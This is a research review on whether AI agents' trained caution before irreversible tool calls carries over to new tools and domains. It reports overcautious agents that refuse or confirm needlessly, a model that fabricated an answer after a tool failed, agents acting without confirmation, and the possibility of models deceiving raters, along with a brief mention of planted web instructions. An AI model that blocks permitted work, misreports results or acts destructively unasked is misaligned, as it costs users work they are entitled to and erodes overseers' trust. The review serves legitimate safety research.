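# Generalization of Trained Agentic Caution to Unfamiliar Tools and Environments

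## What agent caution is and what it means for it to transfer

Agentic caution is the disposition of an AI agent to check, ask, choose a safer route or stop when an action could do serious or lasting harm. Developers train it into language models that act through tools such as email clients, databases, command shells and web browsers, where a mistake can delete a file or spend money before anyone looks at the output. Developers can't train on every tool an agent will later use, because companies connect their own software, outside services change their interfaces, and users bring tasks that nobody foresaw. The value of the training therefore depends on transfer, which means that the agent shows the trained behavior with tools, tasks and domains that were not in the training data.

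A developer might train a calendar agent to ask the user before it calls a tool named `delete_event`. A shop later uses the same agent as a customer assistant and gives it a `cancel_order` tool. Whether the agent asks before cancelling an order depends on what it learned from the calendar training, and more than one lesson is consistent with that training.

### How an agent works

A language model produces text, and it becomes an agent when a program around it treats some of that text as commands. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, sets out the usual arrangement. A message to the model lists the available tools, with some documentation of what each one does and the syntax for using it. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, and the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation as a new message, and calls the model again.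 This cycle repeats until the model ends its turn. When a tool is unfamiliar, its description (name, parameters and documentation) may be the only information the model has about it.

In the shop, a customer writes "cancel my lamp order". The agent calls `list_orders` and sees that order 118 is a lamp and has not shipped. It then calls `cancel_order` with that number, reads the result and reports back. A cautious agent checks with the customer before calling `cancel_order`.

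Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), who study how tool-using agents cope with changed environments, write the history before step t as hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where q is the user's request, each a is an action and each o is the result of the action before it. The model is a policy π(aₜ | hₜ), which assigns a probability to every next action given that history. Asking the user counts as an action. A policy is more cautious when it gives more probability to asking, or to looking something up, at the steps where a direct call would be dangerous.

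Most steps an agent takes are harmless. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) sorts tools by their effects. A "pure" tool computes a result from its inputs, a "read" tool looks at stored data, a "write" tool makes a change that can be corrected later, and a "destructive" tool makes a change that can't be undone. Sending an email counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients have read it. By this standard, `delete_event` and `cancel_order` belong in the same class even though they share no name, argument or object type.

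Two training methods shape the policy. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example conversations and adjusts the model to make the example responses more probable, by minimizing the loss L = −E[log π(a | h)] over the examples. In the calendar data, h ends with a request to delete a meeting and a is a question to the user. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the outcomes, so actions that lead to reward become more frequent, and the resulting behavior depends heavily on what is rewarded. Lv and colleagues trained a small open model with rewards for correct answers, then made a necessary tool fail beyond recovery. The model output a statement that the tool seemed unavailable, but still made up an answer. In these basic forms, neither method scores the reason for an action, so a question to the user gets the same credit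 whatever prompted it.

### Accidents and harmful requests

Caution covers two easily confused dispositions: guarding against accidents during a legitimate task and refusing requests whose purpose is harmful. The *Model Spec* makes a similar distinction in its list of deployment risks. An agent may misunderstand the task, as when a user asks it to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files, or it may understand the task but make a mistake in carrying it out. The *Model Spec* lists harmful instructions separately because their risk comes from doing what the user wants.

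Accident caution depends on what the tool does and which object it touches, while refusal depends on who is asking and why. In the shop, a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order" and the agent picks the wrong one. Asking which order the customer meant would have prevented the mistake. If someone with a stolen password tells the agent to cancel every order in the account, asking for confirmation doesn't help, because the thief will say yes. An agent could keep one of these behaviors in a new domain and lose the other, and a single safety score would not show the difference. Planted instructions, such as a line in a web page telling the agent to forward private data, fall between the two cases. The intent is hostile but the user is honest, so asking the user still works.

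Accident caution can also take forms other than asking. One is suggesting a reversible action. When a user wants old promotional emails deleted, OpenAI would have the model propose archiving them instead, so that the user can recover any it took by mistake. Another is checking before acting. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an agent that must refund one charge, C2, but looks up a different one, C1. The refund may be permissible and may go through, but nothing the agent looked at supports it, even if the two records happen to match.

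### Three rules that fit the same training

Suppose the calendar data contains many conversations in which the agent asks before calling `delete_event`, and many others in which it reads or moves events without asking. At least three rules reproduce all of them. Under the tool rule, the agent asks before this particular tool. Under the word rule, it asks when a word like "delete" appears. Under the consequence rule, it asks before anything irreversible. Since all three produce the same response in every training conversation, they earn the same loss under SFT and the same reward under RL. More calendar data of the same sort will not separate them, and neither will a perfect score on fresh calendar tasks. Other tools will:

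| Call | Tool rule | Word rule | Consequence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_event`, as in training | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| `cancel_order` | Proceed | Ask, if "cancel" is close enough to "delete" | Ask |
| `place_order`, which charges a card | Proceed | Proceed | Ask |
| `delete_cart_item`, which the customer can add back | Proceed | Ask | Proceed |
| `delete_event`, once the calendar keeps deleted events in a trash folder | Ask | Ask | Proceed |

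`cancel_order` is therefore a weaker test than it looks, because an agent that asks before calling it may just be following the word rule, with "cancel" on its list of alarming words. To distinguish that rule from caution about consequences, a test can use a tool that makes a payment but has no alarming word in its name, and another that has an alarming word in its name but does no lasting harm.

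A simple keyword rule can look like good judgment. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave models 156 short scenarios and four possible responses: act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. Three people labeled the same scenarios. Most scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in one feature, such as whether a file is moved to the trash or permanently deleted. Pochampally then wrote a crude rule that asks for permission when one of 14 risk words appears outside the user's instruction. The rule agreed with the majority human label 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs. This shows that a model could score well on agreement while rarely responding to the features that were varied. It isn't evidence that models rely on keywords, because Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, as a deliberate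 counterexample. The models changed their decisions in 45.8% to 70.8% of the pairs. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they acted by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, although about half of the pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

A single result is harder to interpret than the table suggests. An agent that cancels the order without asking may have learned the consequence rule but not known that a cancelled order loses its discount, if the tool description leaves that out. An agent that does ask may not have learned to do so from the calendar training, since many models hesitate over other people's money before any such training. Only a comparison with the same model before the calendar training can show whether the training made the difference. Kovalenko and Redchych made this comparison with calendar and shop tools and found that the confirmation habit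 mostly failed to carry over. The rules also describe only behavior. A model may follow a blend of them, and a record of its calls does not show what it relied on internally.

### What can change between training and use

Moving an agent from a calendar to a shop changes many things at once, and a researcher who wants to know why caution failed has to separate them. A tool's name can change while its function stays the same, as when `delete_event` becomes `remove_entry`. Lv and colleagues treat the reverse as a separate case, in which the familiar name stays and the documented behavior changes. An agent that relies on names will be too bold after the renaming, because it won't recognize `remove_entry` as a deletion. It will be too timid if the calendar gains a trash folder, because it will still treat `delete_event` as irreversible.

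A change of tool set adds, removes or merges tools. The calendar agent might receive `clear_week`, which deletes forty events in one call. A change of interface alters how the agent produces the same effect, so that it deletes the same meeting with a shell command or by clicking on a screen. There may then be no `delete_event` tool, only a `click` tool that takes a pair of coordinates, so the tool rule would not apply.

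A change of domain replaces the requests, tools and results but keeps some of the underlying structure. Lv and colleagues, for example, move an agent from looking up addresses to registering patients, and both tasks follow the same sequence of searching, selecting and confirming. A change of task can leave every tool in place. An agent trained on "delete the Friday meeting" may be asked to "make room for the dentist on Friday", where any deletion would be the agent's own choice. Any of these changes can also affect the rest of a run, because each unfamiliar result enters the history hₜ and influences every later decision.

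### Why harm alone is a poor score

An agent can avoid cancelling the wrong order by never calling `cancel_order`. Kovalenko and Redchych trained one version of Falcon3-3B, a small open model, on ordinary tool-use data and another on data that included tasks the agent should decline because the necessary tool was missing. In the shop environment, the second version committed no safety violations, but it had also practically stopped using tools. It made 0.01 calls per task, compared with 6.20 for the other version, and its task success had fallen from 35.4% to 17.4%. If models were ranked by violations alone, this version would appear to have the best transfer.

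Capable models show a milder form of the same problem. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) built four variants of each workflow by separately changing whether it looked risky and whether the agent had permission. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99.5% for safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B, with its safety training weakened, completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks but scored 66.4% for safety. The paper concludes that current safety mechanisms mostly raise or lower caution across all tasks, and do little to distinguish tasks that look risky from tasks that are risky.

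Researchers therefore score each run separately for safety and helpfulness. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) computes a safety score Rˢ(u, τ) and a helpfulness score Rʰ(u, τ) from the user's request u and the full sequence of actions and results τ. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) also measures the two separately as a model goes through two rounds of training, and reports that 84% of the safety gained in the first round remained after a second round aimed at helpfulness.

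Even two scores, one for completing tasks and one for avoiding harm, can miss needless confirmations. An agent that asks before every call, even to add a lamp to the cart, may finish all its tasks and harm nobody, but it uses up the user's attention. OpenAI warns that confirmations for trivial actions could train users to approve everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement, but neither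 fact easily explains the decline within a session. In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic counts needless check-ins on simple agentic tasks as a fault and denies that an unhelpful response is automatically safe.

A transfer test also has to let the agent act. Pochampally gave models the same 48 scenarios as judgments about a proposed action and as tasks to carry out with tools. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user in 47.5% of the judgments and 4.2% of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a model's judgment about calling a tool such as `cancel_order` is evidently a poor guide to what it does when it can call the tool.

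### Kinds of evidence

Theory gives reasons to expect that caution will transfer less well than ability, or just as well, but it cannot measure how well either transfers. RL experiments in small simulated worlds can show whether a learned safety constraint survives a new task when the researcher knows every hazard, though such worlds are very different from an office or a shop. Controlled fine-tuning experiments use language models and fix the training data, so the experimenter knows which tools are new. Perturbation tests change a single name or description and are the most direct way to tell whether an agent is responding to a surface cue or understands consequences. Held-out evaluations exclude whole domains from training, which measures how far caution transfers but seldom explains why it transfers no further. Other experiments compare training on demonstrations with training on principles.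 Anthropic argues that good judgment in novel situations requires broad principles, and its alignment researchers report that demonstrations of the desired behavior are often insufficient by themselves, which bears directly on whether an agent can learn the consequence rule from examples of `delete_event`. Benchmarks cover many models and applications, but outsiders rarely know what a developer trained on, so they cannot be sure that a domain is unfamiliar to the model. Incidents involve real tools and real losses, but each is a single case without a control group.

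## Theory: whether ability generalizes further than caution

In 2022 Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that an AI's skills will carry over to new situations further than its good behavior will. Writers in this debate call the skills "capabilities" and the intended behavior "alignment", which includes agentic caution. Their reasoning applies to any agent that encounters something its training left out, although they were not writing about calendar tools.

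### Why skill might carry further

Soares (2022) argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that very different kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as countless facts about bags of apples rest on arithmetic. He therefore compares competence to an "attractor well" that systems slide into from many starting points. But in his view, competence does not determine what a system uses it for, and nothing of similar strength pulls that use toward what the developers wanted.

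Soares describes a fictional company that trains its systems in video games to let certain characters remove them from play and to leave the landscape of Minecraft mostly intact. It also trains them not to convince themselves that bad situations are unlikely. Soares predicts that once a system can master fields far outside its training, this last lesson will survive, because it concerns accuracy, but the willingness to be shut down will not. On this view, expecting harm is a belief and generalizes with skill, but the disposition to hold back because of that harm does not.

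In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) proposes a reason why ability would generalize further than caution. He argues that "reality hits back" against wrong beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions and training on those errors corrects them. Training does not similarly correct a goal that fits every test case but goes wrong elsewhere. Researchers call the result goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. Both writers use the example of human evolution, which selected strictly for reproduction but produced a species that can reach the Moon and uses contraception.

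*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire AI, illustrates the mechanism with two examples. In the first, a model has learned to calculate logarithms but has also picked up a habit of wrongly starting the answer with a 2. When code that depends on the answer fails, the model can trace the fault and drop the habit by itself. In the second, training meant to teach kindness has also produced a model that wants to make people dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but there is no failing code to show that it is an error, and whether the model changes anything depends on the values it already has.

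The shop agent faces the same asymmetry. If it calls `cancel_order` with a customer's name where the tool expects an order number, the tool returns an error, the error enters the history, and the agent tries again. It can do this without having been trained on this shop. If it cancels the order without asking, the tool returns the same success message it would have returned after a careful confirmation, so the agent gets no feedback that it should have asked.

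Training can even make a model less cautious. The Goodfire essay argues that training will favor an inner objective that pursues its goal directly over one that makes the model spend extra steps on doubts. Asking the user a question is an extra step, so an RL procedure that rewards only finished orders would gradually remove questions. How strong this pressure is still has to be tested, since most of the safety in the two-round training study survived the round aimed at helpfulness.

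The argument applies less cleanly to accidents than to harmful requests. An agent that deletes a file it needs ten steps later will fail its task, so RL on long tasks will teach it to check before deleting. Task failure corrects this kind of carelessness if the loss affects the agent's own task and occurs before the run ends. A wrongly cancelled order meets neither condition, because the loss falls on the customer, who finds out a week later. Compliance with harmful requests gets no such correction. When a thief asks the agent to cancel every order in a stolen account, each call succeeds and the thief is satisfied. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right about the mechanism, agents should learn some caution about accidents from experience with any tools, while refusal of harmful requests should depend entirely on what developers train.

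Evidence from current agents can test that mechanism, but it is a weak test of Soares's own forecast, which is about systems that can reshape the world and have reasons to resist shutdown. He wrote in advance that he would not count good answers to moral questions as much evidence for or against it.

### Why caution might carry further

Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He starts from a passing remark in a paper on training with human feedback, that the reward model, which scores answers, usually generalizes better than the policy, which produces them. A reward model is often just a small layer on top of a large language model and works well without much effort, which suggests to him that judging answers is easier than producing them. Likewise, results in complexity theory suggest that checking a proof generally takes less work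 than finding one, and young children know when things have gone wrong for them well before they can fix them. Models also have plenty of material to learn human values from, because people write about them constantly.

He argues that an agent unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will generally do fine, whereas an agent unsure how to achieve something has no comparable default. In the shop, an agent that can't tell whether `cancel_order` is reversible can treat it as irreversible and ask. It can do this without knowing anything about the tool, because its uncertainty is the reason to ask. If agents worked this way, caution would transfer to new tools better than skill does.

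The default can make an agent too cautious, as Millidge partly acknowledges. He calls it often suboptimal for agents that must explore, and recommends it for very powerful systems whose values should not change. A shop agent on its first day would be unsure about nearly everything, so it would ask constantly. GPT-5.5's low completion rate on permitted tasks in *AgentBoundary* shows how such conservatism can keep an agent from finishing work it is allowed to do. The default also requires the agent to notice its uncertainty. An agent that learned the word rule would find no alarming word in `place_order`, so the default would not be triggered.

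A larger difficulty is that Millidge's evidence concerns models that judge actions, while an agent is a policy that must choose them. Knowing that it would be wrong to cancel an order unasked does not make an agent ask first. Pochampally's finding that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked far less often in tasks than in judgments is at least consistent with such a gap. Millidge writes that he does not fully understand how to instill values in the part of an agent that acts from learned habit rather than by planning, and that a policy trained hard against a reward model may find the reward model's weak points. Soares expects language models to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. The two writers are closer on judgment than their titles suggest, and they disagree mostly about whether good judgment will govern action. A developer who has a separate model approve each tool call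 relies only on judgment, the ability Millidge has the best reasons to expect will transfer.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* offers some evidence on whether what a model learns from text carries over to its actions. OpenAI trained models on documents intended to shape their alignment before the usual fine-tuning. The effect was visible on tests that closely resembled the documents and weakened as the resemblance decreased. On realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on aligned documents scored about the same as one trained on misaligned documents. OpenAI describes these as early negative results and remains hopeful about other versions of the method, so they are evidence against easy transfer from reading to acting but don't rule it out.

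Another objection to Yudkowsky is that training on human preferences also corrects the model. A commenter in the discussion thread *Will capabilities generalise more?* calls the two forces symmetrical, since both act through a loss function. The reply in the thread is that a loss function captures only what raters reward, and a model can raise its ratings by deceiving them. This reply is weaker for a habit like asking before a deletion than for values in general, because a rater can easily see whether the agent asked. Training can therefore correct the calendar agent, but it does not cover the shop. The same thread also suggests that people are inconsistent mainly about borderline cases, which are not catastrophic to get wrong. This is less reassuring here, because much everyday caution is borderline. Raters who agree that nobody should wipe a database unasked may disagree about a three-dollar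 purchase.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the whole dispute, reconciles the two sides partly by noting that they imagine AIs with different degrees of autonomy. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a system that generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them without new human data, so it keeps creating situations nobody prepared it for. Millidge's argument fits a more closely supervised system. Tool-using agents fall between the two. They seldom invent their own tools, but companies connect new ones faster than developers can train for them, and an agent that runs overnight gets little supervision.

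### Safe behavior as a function of the task

Both sides of this debate argue largely from analogy, but Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, give a mathematical reason to expect caution to transfer poorly. Their argument does not depend on missing feedback, because they assume that a teacher corrects the agent perfectly on every training task. They claim that the safe way to do a task can depend on the task in a more complicated way than does the way an agent would do it without regard to safety. Even perfect lessons on some tasks would then teach the agent less about doing other tasks safely than about doing them at all.

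In their general setup, an environment has a state x, and at each step the agent receives an observation o and chooses an action u. Its policy is u = π(o, history; θ), where θ is the task it is given. A student learns by imitating a teacher on a set of training tasks, and the researchers then compare the student's actions with the teacher's on different tasks. They do this with two teachers, one that ignores safety and one that performs each task safely. They compare actions because safety requirements change how much reward is attainable, which would make comparing rewards misleading.

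Safety takes two forms in this framework. Risk avoidance means staying out of a fixed set of banned states, such as the airspace over a restricted area. Risk handling means continuing to perform well when unexpected problems arise in the environment, as when a gust of wind hits a vehicle or a phishing message reaches a customer-service agent. For the shop agent, avoidance would mean never reaching a state in which an order is cancelled without the customer's agreement, and handling would mean still doing its task well when a web page contains planted instructions.

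The theorem concerns a much simpler world, linear-quadratic control, in which the state changes by a linear rule and the reward is quadratic:

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

rₜ = −xₜᵀ Q xₜ − uₜᵀ R uₜ

In the example of heating a house, the vector x holds each room's deviation from its target temperature, u holds the heater settings, and w holds disturbances such as drafts. The matrix A describes how much of a deviation remains at the next step if nobody acts, while B and D describe the effects of the heaters and the drafts. Q sets the penalty for each deviation, and R sets the penalty for using energy. Q defines the task, because a user who cares most about the bedroom needs different control from one who cares most about the study, even in the same house.

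For every Q there is a best controller of the form u = K(Q)x. The unsafe teacher uses K_unsafe(Q), which maximizes the average reward when disturbances are random and centered on zero. The safe teacher is cautious in that its controller, K_safe(Q), maximizes the reward under the worst sequence of disturbances whose total size, Σ‖wₜ‖², stays within a limit. Control engineers call this H-infinity (H∞) robustness. It is equivalent to minimizing the largest possible ratio of total cost to total disturbance.

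Generalizing across tasks then amounts to learning the function from Q to K. Slutzky and colleagues measure how hard that is by the function's Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest change in output per unit change in input:

Lip(K) = sup ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖, over all pairs of different tasks

If a student knows the right controller for one training task, the right controller for a new task at distance d from it can differ from the known one by as much as Lip(K) × d. A larger Lip(K) therefore requires training tasks that are closer together to give the same assurance.

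### The theorem and a case small enough to solve

Theorem 1 compares the constants for the two teachers:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ [α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))] · Lip(K_unsafe)

‖·‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The factor α, which the paper calls the "alignment factor" (unrelated to AI alignment), lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when the same direction of the system is the slowest to settle, the most responsive to control and the least penalized for control effort. The theorem requires that A, B and D be symmetric and commute with one another and with R, that ‖A‖ stay below a threshold so that deviations die out quickly, and that A and D have some effect in the direction that determines α. The proof derives an upper bound on Lip(K_unsafe) and a lower bound on Lip(K_safe). The lower bound comes from splitting the system into one-dimensional problems.

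In a house with one room, every matrix is a number, and with B = R = α = 1 the coefficient becomes 1/(6‖A‖). At ‖A‖ = 0.1, where a tenth of a deviation remains after each step, the coefficient is 1.67, so the safe function is at least 1.67 times as steep as the unsafe one. At ‖A‖ = 0.2 it is 0.83, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe function is steeper. That guarantee holds only for ‖A‖ below 1/6, although the stability condition allows values up to about 0.26. The coefficient grows without limit as ‖A‖ approaches zero, but rooms with such small ‖A‖ return to their target almost unaided, so the unsafe controller has hardly anything to do for any task.

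The one-room case can be solved by hand. With D = 1 as well, and with a for A and q for Q, the control equations in the paper's appendix give K_safe(q) = −q/(1 − a) until this reaches −a, and −a for every larger q. In absolute value, the steepest slope of K_safe is 1/(1 − a) and that of K_unsafe is a/(1 − a²). The safe function is therefore steeper by a factor of (1 + a)/a, which is 11 at a = 0.1 and 6 at a = 0.2. The guarantee is missing at 0.2 because the bounds in the proof are loose.

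The same solution shows a weakness in the Lipschitz constant as a measure, which is that it records only the steepest stretch of a function. At a = 0.1, the safe controller changes from 0 to −0.1 as q rises from 0 to 0.09, and then stays at −0.1 up to q = 1. For more than nine tenths of the range, the right response is to cancel whatever deviation would otherwise carry over. The unsafe controller changes gently over the whole range. A student of the safe teacher could therefore have the harder function by this measure and still be right about most tasks after seeing one example. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they use the constant as a stand-in for generalization and rely on earlier literature to connect the two.

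In tool use, the flat stretch corresponds to an agent that asks before every call. Its rule does not vary with the task, so the rule's Lipschitz constant is zero and the caution should transfer easily. Selective caution is harder to transfer, but an agent needs it to be useful.

To test whether the safe function is steeper even when the theorem's conditions don't hold, the researchers generated random systems with four and eight dimensions and estimated both constants from thousands of sampled tasks. The average ratio exceeded one throughout, including in systems that violated the conditions and had ‖A‖ as high as 0.7. They excluded tasks for which their solver found no safe controller.

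### From controllers to a customer-records agent

Slutzky and colleagues then trained students in three settings. For linear-quadratic control and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, relative to the size of the teacher's output and multiplied by 10,000. For the customer-records agent, it is the percentage of actions that did not match the teacher's.

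| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic control | Safe | 1.2 | 1265.5 |
| | Unsafe | 13.2 | 14.2 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, risk avoidance | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| | Safe, risk handling | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| | Unsafe | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Customer-records agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the linear-quadratic setting, separate neural networks learned to predict the safe and unsafe controllers from Q, using 64,000 training tasks in a ten-dimensional system. On unseen tasks, the squared error was about 12.7% of the controller's squared size for the safe controller and 0.14% for the unsafe one. Memorization can't fully explain this gap. The safe controller's network did fit its training tasks more closely in ten dimensions, but in a twenty-dimensional system it fitted them less closely than the other network (an error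 of 187.8 against 45.7) and still did worse on unseen tasks (1463.4 against 46.9). All these systems had ‖A‖ = 0.5, which is too large for the theorem's stability condition, so the results are separate evidence rather than a demonstration of the theorem.

The quadcopter is a simulated drone that flies to a target position. In the avoidance version, 25 forbidden cubes hang in the air. In the handling version, an adversary pushes the drone with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. Students learned from flights to 30 targets and then flew to ten others. The table's errors for the training targets come from flights with starting points the students had not seen, and the students of all three teachers did well on these. They had more trouble with the new targets, especially the students of the safe teachers.

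The customer-records experiment is the closest to ordinary tool use. The agent works in a copy of SuiteCRM, a program sales staff use to keep records of customers and deals, and it acts by clicking, filling in fields and sending messages to the user. Slutzky and colleagues considered most of the original benchmark's safety requirements arbitrary, such as filling in the job title before the first name, so they discarded those and wrote seven rules of their own. The agent has to notify the user before saving personal information or a deal worth more than $5,000, and warn the user when a new contact has neither a phone number nor an email address. It also has to flag suspicious entries, such as a phone number that doesn't have exactly ten digits or a due date earlier than the start date. All seven rules guard against accidents during honest work, so the experiment provides no evidence about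 whether agents refuse harmful requests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 served as both teachers, once with the rules in its prompt and once without. Both students were copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, fine-tuned on demonstrations of 24 tasks and tested on six others. Each task is a template, such as creating an account with a given name, phone number and state, and each demonstration fills it with different values. On fresh runs of the training tasks, the two students had similar error rates, 16.5% and 15.8%. On unseen tasks, the error rate barely changed for the unsafe teacher's student, at 16.9%, but rose to 25.9% for the safe teacher's student. Kovalenko and Redchych's calendar and shop experiment also measures both skill and confirmation, and it changes the tools as well.

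Here the tools, program and rules stayed the same, and only the type of record or operation was new. If safe behavior weakens after so small a change, a developer can't infer that it will survive a larger change just because the agent behaves safely on new runs of familiar tasks.

### Testing the inference

That conclusion may not hold for real agents, because the 25.9% error rate measures how far the student departs from its teacher, not how much harm it causes. A quadcopter can take a different route from its teacher's and avoid every cube, or follow the teacher closely and clip a corner. In the customer-records setting, an action counts as correct only if its text matches the teacher's exactly. Warnings are part of messages to the user, so a student that warns at the right moment in different words scores the same as one that never warns.

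This could account for much of the gap. The safe teacher took 9.9 actions per run and the unsafe teacher 8.7, so roughly 12% of the safe teacher's actions were extra, and many of these were presumably warnings. The gap between the students on unseen tasks is nine percentage points, most of which could come from either differently worded warnings or missing ones. The environment's automatic checks of whether a run followed the rules could be used to distinguish the two, but the published comparison uses exact matches. The quadcopter and linear-quadratic results don't have this problem because their actions are numbers, but those tasks are also much less like office work.

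The student model's small size also limits what the result shows. A model with one billion parameters starts with little knowledge of why a wrong phone number would matter to a sales department, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. Larger models may recognize the purpose behind a few warnings and apply it to new records. Slutzky and colleagues also note that they studied only imitation. An agent trained by RL could encounter the failures that follow from a bad entry, and Yudkowsky's own mechanism implies that it would learn something from them.

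The students' training data also limited what they could learn. The paper's appendix on the customer-records experiment states that the student never received the safety rules and had to infer them from the demonstrations. It saw GPT-5.2 send a notice before saving some deals but not others, and had to work out from seven runs of each training task that the boundary was $5,000. A rule about sales stages applies only to deal records, so tasks involving other records could not teach it. The quadcopter students also lacked information, because their input contained the drone's state and the target but not the positions of the cubes. If a cube stood only on the way to a target not used in training, no demonstration needed to show the drone swerving around it.

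These students therefore failed under conditions in which even a good learner would struggle, and Slutzky and colleagues overstate the case by presenting the customer-records result as a sign of something inherent in safety. GPT-5.2 produced the safe demonstrations for all 30 tasks, including the six that its student found hard, using seven written rules rather than imitation. The researchers kept only tasks that both teachers completed on every run, so its performance elsewhere may have been worse, but a capable model with written safety rules could evidently handle those six tasks safely.

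A narrower claim survives, and it is useful for tools. How complicated caution is depends on how the agent represents the task. When the calendar gains a trash folder, one line is added to the tool description. The agent still deletes a meeting with the same `delete_event` call, but the cautious response changes from asking to proceeding. Caution is therefore the steeper function of the description's wording, as in the theorem, but it is a simple function of whether the action can be undone, since the agent asks only when it can't be. Slutzky and colleagues suggest that future work look for representations of tasks and safety that simplify the relationship between them, and reversibility is a natural candidate. An agent that has learned to infer reversibility from an unfamiliar description needs only one rule for the calendar and the shop, whereas an agent that relies on names and phrasing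 would need examples from both.

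## Reinforcement learning experiments on carrying safety constraints to new tasks

An RL agent observes the consequences of its mistakes, whereas Slutzky and colleagues' students only imitated a teacher. Researchers have tried several ways to transfer what an agent learns about danger from one task to another. Most of the experiments use simulated robots and small grid worlds.

### Keeping the limit separate from the task

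RL researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The agent is in a state s and takes an action a, which earns a reward r(s, a) and leads to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d. The agent then needs a policy π that solves

maximize J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ d

where J(π, f) = E[Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ)] is the expected total of f over a run. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, gives later steps less weight.

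The shop agent might earn a reward of 1 for each finished request and incur a cost of 1 whenever it cancels an order without the customer's agreement. With γ = 1 and d = 0.01, the constraint allows an average of one such cancellation per hundred runs. Only a limit of zero rules them out. A common training method applies ordinary RL to the combined reward r − λc. After each round, it raises λ if the cost was above the limit and lowers λ if the cost was below.

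The cost c is kept separate from the reward r because c may stay the same when r changes. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A developer who already has a cost for broken plates can give the robot a new reward and keep the cost. But the robot still has to learn which movements in the new task break plates, and if it learns this by trial and error, it will break some.

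### Predicting accidents with a safety critic

A safety critic can spare the agent many of those trials. In RL, a critic is a network that estimates what will follow from an action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one to estimate the discounted chance of a later failure:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

I(s) is 1 if the robot has failed in state s, for example by falling, and 0 otherwise. If it has not failed, its risk is γ times the expected risk at the next step.

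The robot first practices in a setting where failures do little harm, because the critic needs examples of failure to learn from. In early, nearly random runs, however, the robot soon falls even after a careful step, so a critic trained on those runs would rate almost every action as dangerous. The critic therefore trains on runs in which it already filters the robot's actions. On the new task, the policy proposes several actions, and the program discards those the critic rates above a risk threshold and picks among the rest. If none remains, it takes the least risky one. The policy keeps learning from the new task's reward throughout.

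In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 meters per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. With a critic, it fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster speed, and a robot with the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often. The method also worked when the researchers increased the friction of the feet by 25%. On a harder task, a simulated hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. The hand dropped the cube less often with the critic than without it, but it also earned less reward because the filter was too cautious.

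These changes are modest, since the robot keeps the same body and falling still counts as failure. The paper's safety guarantee assumes that practice covered every state and action that comes up in the new task, and an unfamiliar tool breaks that assumption. The critic also gives little weight to distant failures. With the paper's default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, a fall certain to happen in six steps scores 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12, so the program blocks the action, but a fall seven steps away scores 0.08 and the action passes. A robot may still be able to catch itself with seven steps left. A shop agent would need a far longer horizon to account for a complaint that arrives a week later.

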